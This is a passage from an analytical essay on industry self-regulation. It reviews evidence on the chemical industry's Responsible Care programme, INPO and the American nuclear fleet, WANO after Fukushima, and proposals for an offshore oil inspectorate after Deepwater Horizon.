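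The security code came quickly because a committee of the council was already working on security on 11 September 2001. *Caring about responsible care* (Basta, 2004), an admiring column in a trade magazine, reports that the committee issued fairly detailed recommendations within weeks of the attacks. The associations for oil, gas and electricity companies took a year or two to issue recommendations, which their members could apparently ignore.

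Publishing figures addressed an older complaint that members withheld information. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 members' facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to disclose. Only about a tenth answered all nine, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information. Even after the reform, the council refused to tell Li and colleagues which companies had belonged to the programme between 2002 and 2004, despite repeated telephone calls and e-mails.

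### What the auditors check

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019) lists what a company must show an auditor. The company needs a policy from senior management, a method for finding hazards and ranking their risks, targets with deadlines, training, emergency plans and internal audits. After an accident, it must judge how serious the event was, look for the root cause if warranted, and correct what it finds. Senior managers must review the whole system periodically.

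The specification contains no emission limit or minimum reduction. The company decides what to measure, how to measure it and what counts as good performance. In principle, a company that aimed to cut its releases by 1 percent a year could pass as easily as one that aimed for 20 percent, if each had a sound procedure for setting its target and followed it.

Even so, the audits went further than the optional visits of the 1990s, because members could not refuse them. Auditors examine a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. A company can choose a combined audit that also covers ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. From January 2014 auditors had to pay extra attention to process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks, and the council gave them a checklist for it (*RCMS/RC14001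 Transition*, 2013).

The audited company hires and apparently pays the auditor. DQS's *RC 14001® and RCMS® Certification*, a page for prospective clients, offers each company a customised plan and quote. Another audit firm, SAI Global, promises clients audits that are "relevant to your business needs". An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. INPO was also funded by its members, but a nuclear plant that disliked its inspectors could not hire different ones.

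The auditors are outside the trade association but work to its rules. An accreditation body must approve each auditing firm, and ANAB's *RCMS® Approval Program and Audit Service Providers* describes ANAB as the only body that does so for the council's management system. But ANAB applies the council's requirements and procedures. According to SRI Quality System Registrar, one of the approved firms, the council also set up a Technical Oversight Board to oversee the entire process, including the approval of auditors.

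If an audit finds a fault, the company must first find the cause and correct it. The specification requires no fine or other penalty. A company that never obtained a certificate would fail a condition of membership, so the ultimate sanction is still expulsion, as it was in the 1990s. But certification gives the council a way to identify such a member.

### Members' pollution before certification

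Whether certification helped depends partly on how the programme performed without it. King and Lenox found that members cut their toxic emissions no faster than other companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, reached a harsher conclusion from 1988–2001 data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger set out to correct for self-selection, since companies chose whether to join. An earlier draft of theirs, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, explains how this can mislead in either direction. The programme can look less effective than it is if companies that struggle to cut pollution join to learn from others, and more effective if companies that already plan cuts join for the publicity. King and Lenox avoided some of this problem by comparing each company with itself, but that comparison rested on few companies.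 The draft also criticises their data on changes in output, because a plant whose production had fallen by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used instrumental variables. An instrument here is something that makes a plant's owner more likely to join the programme but has no other connection with that plant's pollution. For example, Dow might face local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining would then cost Dow less, because it would have to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joined, its plant in Louisiana would become a member's plant too, but the pressure in New Jersey would give Dow no direct reason to change anything there.

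For firms with several plants, they therefore used characteristics of the firm's other plants. The draft lists the share of those plants' pollution under strict federal standards, how polluting their sectors were, and the neighbourhoods around them. This method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, and it cannot be used for firms with a single plant. For the full sample, they used the share of each sector that had joined Responsible Care and whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. Such firms had presumably joined for the lobbying and other services, and many stayed when the code became compulsory.

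With these corrections, members' plants had 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution relative to plant size was 15.1 percent higher. Pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4 percent a year, so membership set the average plant back by nearly four years. Members' emissions were higher than they would have been if the owners had stayed out, but they were not necessarily rising.

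The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The draft used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. Its main estimate was an increase of about 5 percent, which was not statistically significant, with a range from a 2 percent cut to a 12 percent rise. In the draft's unadjusted averages, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year, against 2.6 percent for non-members, although a few very dirty plants can dominate an average of this kind. The conclusion that members did worse therefore depends heavily on the instruments. An instrument can pass statistical tests and still be bad, and companies that had belonged to the association before 1989 may have polluted more for reasons the data did not record. The draft and the published paper provide firmer support for the conclusion that the programme did not make the average plant cleaner.

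A few plants may have benefited. The draft found a significant reduction in pollution at about 1 percent of members' plants, and the programme's effect was more favourable at plants that had been dirty the year before, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other companies. Cleaner plants were more likely to join and then let their performance slip. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that companies treated membership as a substitute for cutting pollution, but could not test either explanation. They acknowledge that the programme may have spread cleaner methods to non-members, which would make it look less effective than it was.

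### Members' accidents

The same two economists found that the programme made accidents much less likely. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same period. It counted accidents that companies had to report to the federal workplace safety agency because they killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital. The instrument for participation was the share of a firm's toxic releases that were hazardous air pollutants. The law already obliged firms to cut these pollutants, which made the programme's pledge on pollution easier to accept, but air-pollution equipment does little to prevent accidents such as falls and tank explosions.

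They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. For accidents that involved process safety or a breach of rules related to the programme's codes, the reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants, or 85.9 percent. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give the underlying rates in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, a set of slides on the study.

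| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members, as modelled | Members if they had not joined, as modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 4.31 |
| Process safety and code-related accidents | 0.74 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 6.70 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

Members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants. The estimated benefit comes from the last column, in which members' plants would have been almost four times as accident-prone as non-members' if their owners had not joined. Some difference is plausible, since members' plants were larger and probably more dangerous, but the column cannot be right as it stands. It shows 6.70 process safety and code-related accidents for every 4.31 accidents in total, although the first group is a subset of the second. The first two reductions were also significant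 only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard, and the reduction in fatal accidents was not significant.

A second method gave a smaller and more believable estimate. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with non-members' plants that had resembled them in measurable ways, and found that the programme reduced accidents by 0.66 per 100 plants. The actual rate was 1.59, so without the programme it would have been about 2.25, which makes the reduction a little under 30 percent. That would still save the industry about $180 million a year. The programme probably did prevent accidents, but how many is unknown, because matching cannot correct for differences that nobody measured.

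### Why safety could improve without cleaner air

An explosion can kill a company's own workers, stop production and raise its insurance costs. Barnett and King found that it can also lower the value of other chemical companies. But routine emissions mostly harm people who live nearby, and many are legal. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that several of the chemicals in the federal inventory were not regulated, so a company that released less of them did not necessarily earn more.

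Improving safety also cost less than reducing emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the programme's signed reports, meetings of chief executives and self-audits worked by drawing senior managers' attention to hazards. Workers had good reason to cooperate because they were the most likely to get hurt. Managers could not reduce emissions by paying attention alone, and often had to redesign a process or buy waste-treatment equipment.

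In terms of the ten-firm model, an accident has a large cost to the firm itself (L) and to each of the others (S), while many precautions cost little (a small c). Routine pollution has a small L and S, and reducing it often costs a lot. Chemical companies therefore had good reason to press one another about explosions but little reason to do so about legal emissions, even though their code covered both. Plant managers may also have given priority to the codes most likely to prevent another Bhopal.

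### After outside auditors arrived

In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna tested whether certification changed emissions. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. This comparison controls for trends that affected the whole industry, such as new laws or a recession. They found no statistically discernible effect on average.

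In their 2013 draft, members' and non-members' plants reduced emissions at about the same percentage rate after certification. The gap between the average member's plant and the average non-member's plant narrowed by about 58,000 pounds of emissions a year, a highly significant change, but members had started with higher emissions, so an equal percentage cut removed more pounds. Comparing pounds alone could have misled them into crediting certification. The draft also found some signs of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have needed a few years to work, but these signs were too weak to settle the matter.

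*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years, and again found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, which weakens this evidence. In a 2014 draft of the paper, which used a larger sample, members' facilities had only 55 accidents in 16 years. The draft's central estimate was a slight increase in accidents after certification, but the margin of error included a halving of the rate.

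In the draft, Li and colleagues also test the effect of membership itself, using a model similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's. They find no significant safety advantage for members between 1995 and 2010, and suggest that the programme's benefits came early or that other companies had caught up by then. The earlier accident study's instrument for membership, a firm's share of hazardous air pollutants, no longer helped predict whether a firm had joined.

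Certified management systems have appeared more effective elsewhere. The two studies of ISO 14001 that Vidovic and colleagues judge most systematic in their draft both found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. But facilities generally chose to seek that certificate, whereas the council required every member to be certified, including those that had joined for the lobbying. The comparison may also have understated the effect of the council's programme. Basta reported in 2004 that another association, of specialty chemical makers, had licensed Responsible Care and made it compulsory for its members. If the researchers counted those companies as outsiders, some plants in their comparison group had been following the same code.

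The evidence on the certified programme is thin. The two published papers share two of their three authors, and their data end in 2010, when members had completed only two rounds of audits. The papers don't show that certification did no good, but they also don't support citing Responsible Care as proof that outside auditors make self-regulation work.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The American Chemistry Council still requires its members to obtain certification. According to its *Management System Certification*, members must conform to one of the council's two specifications and to separate codes on product safety, process safety and security. The product and process safety codes date from 2012. Members must also measure their performance and report it publicly, according to *Chemical Responsible Care*, a guide to the programme from another audit firm, BSI. These reports make it easier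 to follow a company over time, but researchers measuring the programme's effect also need comparable figures from outsiders and a reliable list of members.

In Canada, where the programme began, the codes remained essentially unchanged for twenty years. The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care Commitments* (2025) says that by then the public expected much more of companies on climate change, chemicals in consumer products, resource depletion and business ethics. The association believed the programme was still delivering improvements but no longer met those expectations.

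US federal regulators have also used outside audits. At the end of 2016 the EPA issued amendments to its chemical accident rules that required third-party audits and root-cause investigations for some hazardous processes, and wider public access to information about chemical hazards. The agency has since revised those rules. Federal requirements like these also bind companies outside the council, and a company cannot escape them by leaving it.

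## INPO's record under competition, 1990 to 2026

Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member of INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could with chemical companies to test Responsible Care. The nuclear industry's record has improved greatly since 1979, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused.

In the early 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, unplanned, because its instruments had detected a fault. By 2010 a typical reactor went a year without such a shutdown. Reactors produced less than 60 percent of their possible output in 1980, about two-thirds in 1990 and nearly 90 percent in 2000, and have stayed at around 90 percent or a little higher since. The combined radiation dose to workers at an average reactor fell by roughly 90 percent between 1980 and 2010.

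INPO's own measures also show progress. It now monitors plants continuously and sorts them into four categories by how much attention they need. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, the executive who runs INPO's work with utilities, said that nearly 70 percent of stations were in the category that needs least attention, and that INPO wanted 90 percent there by 2030. INPO also aims to halve, between 2020 and 2030, the number of events that could lead to something worse, and Place said the industry had beaten the target every year.

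The United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding, as Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, points out. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because serious accidents are rare even when safety is mediocre. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If accidents strike at random with a probability of p per reactor-year, the chance of having none in that time is about

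e^(−4,500p)

which falls to 5 percent when p is 1 in 1,500. So at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the clean record rules out only accident rates higher than that. For a fleet of 95 reactors, 1 in 1,500 would still mean an accident about every 16 years.

### Other reasons for the improvement

Much else was changing when INPO began work. After Three Mile Island the NRC tightened its rules on equipment, training and emergency procedures. Plants that had been new in the 1970s got past their early faults, and their staff gained experience. Several troubled plants closed in the 1990s, which raised the industry's average performance. Owners with only one or two reactors sold them to companies that specialised in running them.

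Some states also began to pay for good performance. From 1988, for example, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California received a fixed price for every kilowatt-hour the plant produced, and output rose substantially. By the end of 1990, schemes of this kind covered sixty reactors in sixteen states. Davis and Wolfram (2011) report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that studies from the time found mixed results.

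Economists can partly separate these explanations. Davis and Wolfram compared companies that ran different numbers of reactors and found that consolidation improved efficiency but explained very little of the gain after the late 1990s. Few reactors opened or closed in those years, so closures cannot explain that gain either, though they may have contributed to the earlier gain. Competition cannot explain the earlier gain, because most of it came before any utility had sold a reactor.

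INPO's effect is much harder to separate from the NRC's. Both reached every plant in the country at about the same time, and both worked on training and on how plants learn from mistakes. If a plant had fewer shutdowns in 1990 than in 1980, its operators may have followed INPO's advice, obeyed a new federal rule, or done both because INPO and the NRC asked for the same thing.

In a master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) built a model at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of how information passes between INPO and the industry. She then connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility, so that what the simulated utility learned through INPO could affect how its plant ran. According to Camacho, the results showed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when INPO's work was ostensibly about safety.

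The thesis offers a plausible account of how INPO could help. Operators who learn of a faulty pump at another plant can fix their own before it fails. But the simulation assumes how much utilities learn from such warnings, so it cannot show that real utilities learned that much, and its result does not measure INPO's effect.

Place himself gives the utilities' staff most of the credit for the industry's improvement. INPO would still have achieved a good deal if it only helped them learn faster from one another.

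### Reactors on the open market

For INPO's first twenty years, most of its members were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so they didn't lose customers by spending on safety. But a utility lost little money if it ran a reactor badly, because it could run a more expensive coal or gas plant instead and the state would usually raise prices to cover the difference.

In the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition and encouraged utilities to sell their power stations. Between 1999 and 2007, 48 of the country's 103 reactors passed to independent producers, which sold electricity at wholesale market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. If INPO had worked only because its members were comfortable monopolies, its influence should have weakened at these plants.

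Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested whether safety suffered. She compared the change in safety at the reactors that changed hands with the change over the same years at reactors that stayed under price regulation. This removes the effect of nationwide trends, as the comparison of certified and other chemical plants did. She also accounted for differences in the plants' technology and size.

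Safety seemed to improve at the plants that changed hands. They had fewer sudden changes in power that indicated a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman describes the estimates as noisy because such events are rare, but they held up when she varied the analysis. The plants also ran more. Davis and Wolfram estimate that competition and consolidation together raised operating efficiency by 10 percent, mostly through fewer and shorter outages. This added more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about a twentieth of what American reactors produced in 2009.

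Davis and Wolfram also looked at automatic shutdowns. Their best estimate was a decrease, which narrowly missed statistical significance, but they could rule out an increase of more than 5 percent.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns and disputed the improvement. The effect of selling a plant became much smaller after they corrected what they considered errors in the data and method, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Their criticism does not directly address fires, enforcement or radiation, and the lack of a clear improvement in shutdowns does not show that safety declined. It is reasonable to conclude that competition did no visible harm to safety, but it is much less certain that it helped.

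Hausman's explanation is that an accident became more expensive for the owner. A reactor costs a great deal to build but little to run, so a producer in a competitive market loses almost the full price of each megawatt-hour it fails to produce when the plant stops. In Davis and Wolfram's example, a typical two-reactor plant selling at $60 per megawatt-hour earns an extra $52 million a year, or about $120,000 for each additional hour, if it runs for 85 percent of the year instead of 80 percent. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

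In the ten-firm model, competition raised L, the cost of an accident to the firm that has it. If lost sales pushed L above 1,000, the firm would take the precaution without pressure from the other firms.

Competition also did little to raise r, the business that a careful firm loses to its rivals. A nuclear plant normally sells all the electricity it can produce, however much it spends on training. The restructured market was therefore a weaker test of INPO than a market in which the most careful firm sells less or reaches the market last.

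Hausman's comparison provides little direct evidence about INPO's effect, because plants in both groups belonged to it. If INPO made every plant safer by the same amount, her method would remove that benefit along with the other national trends. Her results do show that self-regulation and competition could coexist without a visible loss of safety. INPO may have helped prevent such a loss, but so may the NRC, the insurer or the owners' wish to keep selling electricity.

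Hausman adds that her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. Without that threat, an owner might keep earning money from a plant that needed repairs. She warns that the results may not hold for a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has few future profits to protect. Her data cover minor events, on the assumption that plants with fewer of them are also less likely to have a catastrophe, which proved wrong at Davis-Besse.

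### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is the Ohio plant whose stuck valve had foreshadowed the accident at Three Mile Island. In March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers found a hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. GAO (2004) called the hole the most serious safety issue the US nuclear industry had faced since Three Mile Island.

The lid, or vessel head, holds in water at high temperature and pressure. Tubes pass through it to the mechanisms that move the control rods. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. According to the NRC, heat and pressure can crack the tubes and let water seep out. The water evaporates and leaves the acid on top of the vessel, where it can eat into the steel.

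At Davis-Besse three of the tubes had cracked, and the acid had made a hole about four inches by five, and six inches deep. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 165 millimetres of carbon steel normally protected the top of the vessel, but in the damaged area only the inner lining remained, 6.35 millimetres of stainless steel. The lining resisted the acid and was all that kept the cooling water in. Tests also found a second, much smaller cavity nearby.

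The damage had developed over years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that NRC investigators found evidence of corrosion from at least as early as 1998. The plant was supposed to have a programme for finding and cleaning up boric acid, but its owner, FirstEnergy, did not properly remove the deposits from the vessel head or recognise the signs of corrosion. An NRC inspection report lists clues elsewhere in the containment building among the missed opportunities to catch the problem.

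The NRC had missed it as well. GAO's report includes a picture of the rust and boric acid that the NRC's inspector at the plant saw on the vessel head during refuelling in 2000. By late 2001 the agency was concerned about cracked tubes at plants of this type, yet it let Davis-Besse keep running until 16 February 2002. At a meeting after the discovery, an NRC commissioner said the agency needed to understand how its inspections could have missed damage that developed over several years.

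The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. It blamed the NRC, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, and the nuclear industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience at other plants. It also found that FirstEnergy had not ensured that safety problems got enough attention, and that the NRC had not used the information it already had in assessing the plant. Corrosion of this kind was unusual, but there had been two earlier cases, both in 1987.

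The criticism of the industry applies directly to INPO, which the utilities had founded partly to make sure such lessons reached every plant. INPO was also sending teams to plants about every two years, so one probably visited Davis-Besse at least once while acid was corroding the top of the reactor. But there is no public record for Davis-Besse like Pate's letter about Peach Bottom, so outsiders cannot compare what INPO's inspectors thought of the plant with the reactor's actual condition.

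A corroding vessel head also does not show up in the usual statistics, because it causes no fire or automatic shutdown. The plant goes on producing electricity until the steel fails or someone inspects it. To inspect it, an owner had to stop the reactor or extend a refuelling shutdown, and lose the sales. This precaution is much harder to take than better training, because it costs the most when the plant is otherwise running well. Utilities in the FirstEnergy group still owned Davis-Besse in 2002, so it was not one of the reactors that independent producers had bought. But all owners, regulated or not, have some reason to put off a shutdown.

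INPO responded by trying to define the attitudes that should have prevented the damage. Its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) cites Davis-Besse as an example of the problems that develop when a plant's safety environment receives too little attention. INPO wrote it with an advisory group of mostly industry executives, including one from another FirstEnergy plant. The document defines a safety culture as the values and behaviour that make nuclear safety "the overriding priority", and sets out eight principles, such as personal responsibility for safety and a questioning attitude.

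Some details of the principles closely fit the failure. Staff should investigate anything abnormal promptly and periodically review such signs as a group, and managers should recognise the danger of relying on a narrow set of performance figures. Executives' bonuses should favour long-term performance and safety. Decision-makers should distinguish between what the rules allow and what is prudent. Staff should also brief senior executives and directors periodically on what oversight groups have found, which would have helped at Peach Bottom, where INPO's warnings took years to reach the board.

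INPO encouraged managers to compare these principles with their daily practice. In the document, it did not discuss how its own evaluations had dealt with Davis-Besse or promise a different kind of inspection. The plant stayed closed for two years, and the NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had corrected its organisational problems.

### Start-ups outside the institute

For decades the companies that ran American reactors were utilities or had bought their plants from one. Dozens of new companies, many of them started by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, now want to build reactors, and most have never built one. Nine companies are taking part in a Department of Energy pilot programme for new designs. President Trump set the programme a goal of starting sustained nuclear reactions by 4 July 2026. In April, Camacho reported that only one of the nine had joined INPO's programme for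 reactor suppliers, which is separate from full membership.

| Position in April 2026 | Companies in the pilot programme |
|---|---|
| Already in INPO's supplier programme | Natura Resources |
| Hoped to join, perhaps in 2026 | Oklo |
| Thought joining an INPO programme was possible but made no commitment | Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy |
| Replied without saying whether they would join | Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy |
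| Did not reply | Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics |

An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit. INPO had developed its methods for large plants, and the company first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. In the meantime, it would use best practices from INPO and other sources. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said more bluntly that these businesses are trying to make money and will question anything that doesn't directly contribute to profit. Newcomers have not yet seen INPO improve a plant's reliability, so they tend to see it as more red tape.

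Developers may also be reluctant to share what they know. Place told Gallier that they understandably want to protect their designs, and that INPO was preparing confidentiality agreements so that it could talk to them. Utilities had fewer secrets to keep from one another because they mostly bought their reactors from the same few manufacturers.

Place mainly answers the start-ups with the argument that united the utilities in 1979, that a serious accident at any reactor would cause trouble for all of them. He also argues that costs fall when companies help one another improve. INPO invites newcomers to join a committee that advises it on how to adapt, and it has already helped a Chinese plant with an unconventional gas-cooled reactor begin operating. By April, 11 reactor companies were in INPO's supplier programme, seven more had signed confidentiality agreements with INPO, and another five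 were in early talks with it. Place said these included most of the leading companies in the new market, and that some of the few INPO had not yet spoken to were in the pilot programme.

The argument about shared reputation is probably correct, but it may not persuade a start-up to join. A utility with ten large reactors could lose an enormous investment if the public turned against nuclear power. A company with one small prototype has only its investors' money at stake, and slower progress could make it lose their support or fall behind competitors. Its accident would still hurt every utility. Start-ups can also benefit from the public's confidence in existing plants without having helped to earn it.

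The insurance rules that keep utilities in INPO do not yet bind these companies in the same way. The pilot reactors can start under Department of Energy authority, and in January Place said that INPO had not settled its role there. The pressure should increase if the companies start selling electricity. Any that use either of the NRC's two established licensing routes must meet its training rule, and INPO runs the accreditation that utilities use to meet it. Five-member panels, with three members from outside the nuclear utilities, decide every six years whether to renew accreditation. Camacho also notes that insurers look to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

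TerraPower, a developer outside the pilot programme but already in the supplier programme, has since gone further. On 21 July 2026 it announced that INPO had accepted it as a member. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that both organisations celebrated this as a first. Its decision suggests that at least some newcomers consider membership worth having, though it does not commit any of the nine.

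### Fewer federal inspections

While INPO tries to recruit the newcomers, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less. At the direction of the White House, the agency is moving resources from oversight to licensing. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the reduction by arguing that the industry's safety culture is extremely robust. He told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Before he joined the commission, Nieh was an executive at Southern Nuclear and had been on loan to INPO since June 2024.

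The industry had asked for such cuts. In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, urged the NRC to drop or simplify some routine inspections and eliminate duplicate ones. It also proposed fewer resident inspectors, or none, at advanced reactors shown to pose less risk. The institute argued that the changes would improve safety by directing effort towards the problems that matter most, and said it did not want to replace the NRC.

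This argument has some merit. More inspections do not help if inspectors look at the wrong things, and the NRC had its own inspectors at Davis-Besse while the acid was eating through the steel. INPO also examines matters that the NRC usually leaves alone, such as how well a company's headquarters is run. But INPO also failed to prevent the damage, so Davis-Besse is a poor argument for relying on either of them alone. The NRC had already relied on INPO once, when it cut its own management inspections in the early 1980s.

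The plants' good record is also weak support for fewer inspections, because they achieved it while the NRC was inspecting them. Hausman's explanation of why competition did no harm depends on a regulator that finds unsafe plants and can close them. INPO also has less power over an executive who does not expect the NRC to follow up on INPO's criticism. The safety culture that Nieh praises developed at utilities that have belonged to INPO for decades, so it offers little reassurance about a start-up that has never joined.

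## Attempts to copy INPO in world nuclear power and offshore oil

Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, the utilities' own insurer requires membership, and a single regulator can close a plant. Nuclear operators abroad and American oil companies set up bodies of their own after later disasters, but those bodies did not have all of these advantages.

### A world association without a world regulator

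Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in May 1989, three years after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. *Post-Fukushima WANO*, a summer school talk by WANO's managing director (Felgate 2012), explains that the operators had realised an accident at one plant would affect every plant. American utilities had reached the same conclusion in 1979.

Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant belongs to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which had 120 members in 2012. It has an office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Like INPO, it sends engineers from other companies to review plants, and it circulates reports of incidents. But its members answer to different national regulators and have no common insurer. If a utility ignores WANO's advice, only the authorities in its own country can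 force it to act.

WANO struggled to get some members to do even the basics. Felgate (2011) said that WANO aimed to review each station every six years, but 21 stations were behind schedule and some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. It also wanted at least one incident report a year from each reactor, but about 30 reactors sent none. In 2010, 62 percent of the most important incidents related directly to experience the industry already had. Plants' performance had improved over twenty years but levelled off in the last five, and the worst quarter of plants had not caught up with the best.

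### What the reviews missed at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The plant lost the electricity it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

By that August WANO had reviewed every nuclear station in the world at least once, including TEPCO's. Felgate acknowledged that WANO had focused more on preventing accidents than on limiting their damage. He expected it to make emergency preparedness and severe accident management core subjects of its reviews, to start examining used fuel storage, and to take on some role in design. So before 2011, a TEPCO plant could have done well in a review without anyone checking whether it could survive a wave higher than its designers had assumed.

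Fukushima Daiichi may well have looked good on the subjects that reviewers did cover. INPO (2012), in a follow-up to its accident report, described well-maintained equipment and well-organised work spaces on the morning of the earthquake. In a 2013 report, TEPCO compared the plant with Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres away, which kept one outside power line and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown. TEPCO concluded that the result would probably have been the same if the two plants had swapped workforces. The company had an interest in blaming the tsunami, but if it was right, better operators would probably not have saved the plant.

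The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a research institute in Washington, found that preliminary simulations in 2008 had suggested TEPCO was seriously underestimating the risk from tsunamis. TEPCO did not follow them up, and reported them to the Japanese regulator only on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. The regulator had failed to review the simulations. Japanese operators also knew that European operators had strengthened their plants after a flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999, but nobody made TEPCO act on this knowledge. TEPCO admitted that when it worked on new reactor designs from the late 1990s, it had hardly considered adding safety features to its existing reactors.

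Six days after the earthquake, WANO asked every operator to check whether its plants could cope with floods, a total loss of power and other events beyond what their designers had planned for. It received answers for every commercial reactor except those at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants. The answers revealed 218 cases in which equipment that a plant would need after an earthquake was not rated to withstand one. In another 79 cases, emergency equipment was missing or did not work. These gaps had gone uncorrected at plants that WANO had already reviewed.

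WANO then drew up 12 projects, including work on emergency plans, severe accidents and fuel storage, and reports that it and its members completed them. It also began moving from reviews every six years to every four, with a follow-up after two, according to WANO's *Peer Review*. It reviews companies as well as individual stations, which is important because INPO had traced Peach Bottom's problems to headquarters. Reviewers now check whether a plant properly manages the design features that keep it safe, but they still do not evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

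WANO keeps its reviews confidential, as INPO does. One of its officials told NS Energy that confidentiality builds trust among members, and he would not even share the results of a review of WANO's own offices. A September 2012 agreement allows WANO to exchange information with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body. But the agency cannot close a plant, so a warning from WANO still has little effect in a country with a weak regulator.

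### A commission recommends an INPO for oil

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the Deepwater Horizon rig above it exploded. Eleven men died, nine of whom worked for the rig's operator, Transocean. A third company, Halliburton, had prepared the cement meant to seal the well, although the mixture had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests.

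President Obama appointed a national commission, which published its report in January 2011. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission argued that government regulation was essential but could not reduce the risk enough on its own. Regulators would never know as much about deepwater drilling as the industry, but an industry inspectorate could hire or borrow the industry's experts, as INPO did. Oil companies could afford an inspectorate and had reason to want one, because a disaster at any company could threaten the whole industry's access to the Gulf.

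The commission was wary of self-regulation without strong government oversight. It cited the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision in 2004 to let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed".

It also thought that rules and attitudes affected safety at sea. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in American waters as for those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

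The commission rejected the American Petroleum Institute (API) as the host for an inspectorate because it was the industry's main lobbyist, although it had the technical expertise and already wrote many of the industry's safety standards. Industry officials had told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. The government had adopted many of those standards as regulations, so the regulations had the same weaknesses.

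API's record supports the commission's view. In 1991 the federal regulator proposed that every offshore company should have a safety management system, with procedures for tasks such as analysing hazards and maintaining equipment. Companies asked for time to develop a voluntary approach, and API published one in 1993. Interest later faded, according to *U.S. Offshore Safety Regulation Pertaining to Safety Culture*, a chapter of a 2016 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In 1998, 70 companies accounting for 85 percent of offshore production took part in the regulator's voluntary survey of safety performance. By 2009 only 17 did, accounting for 47 percent of production.

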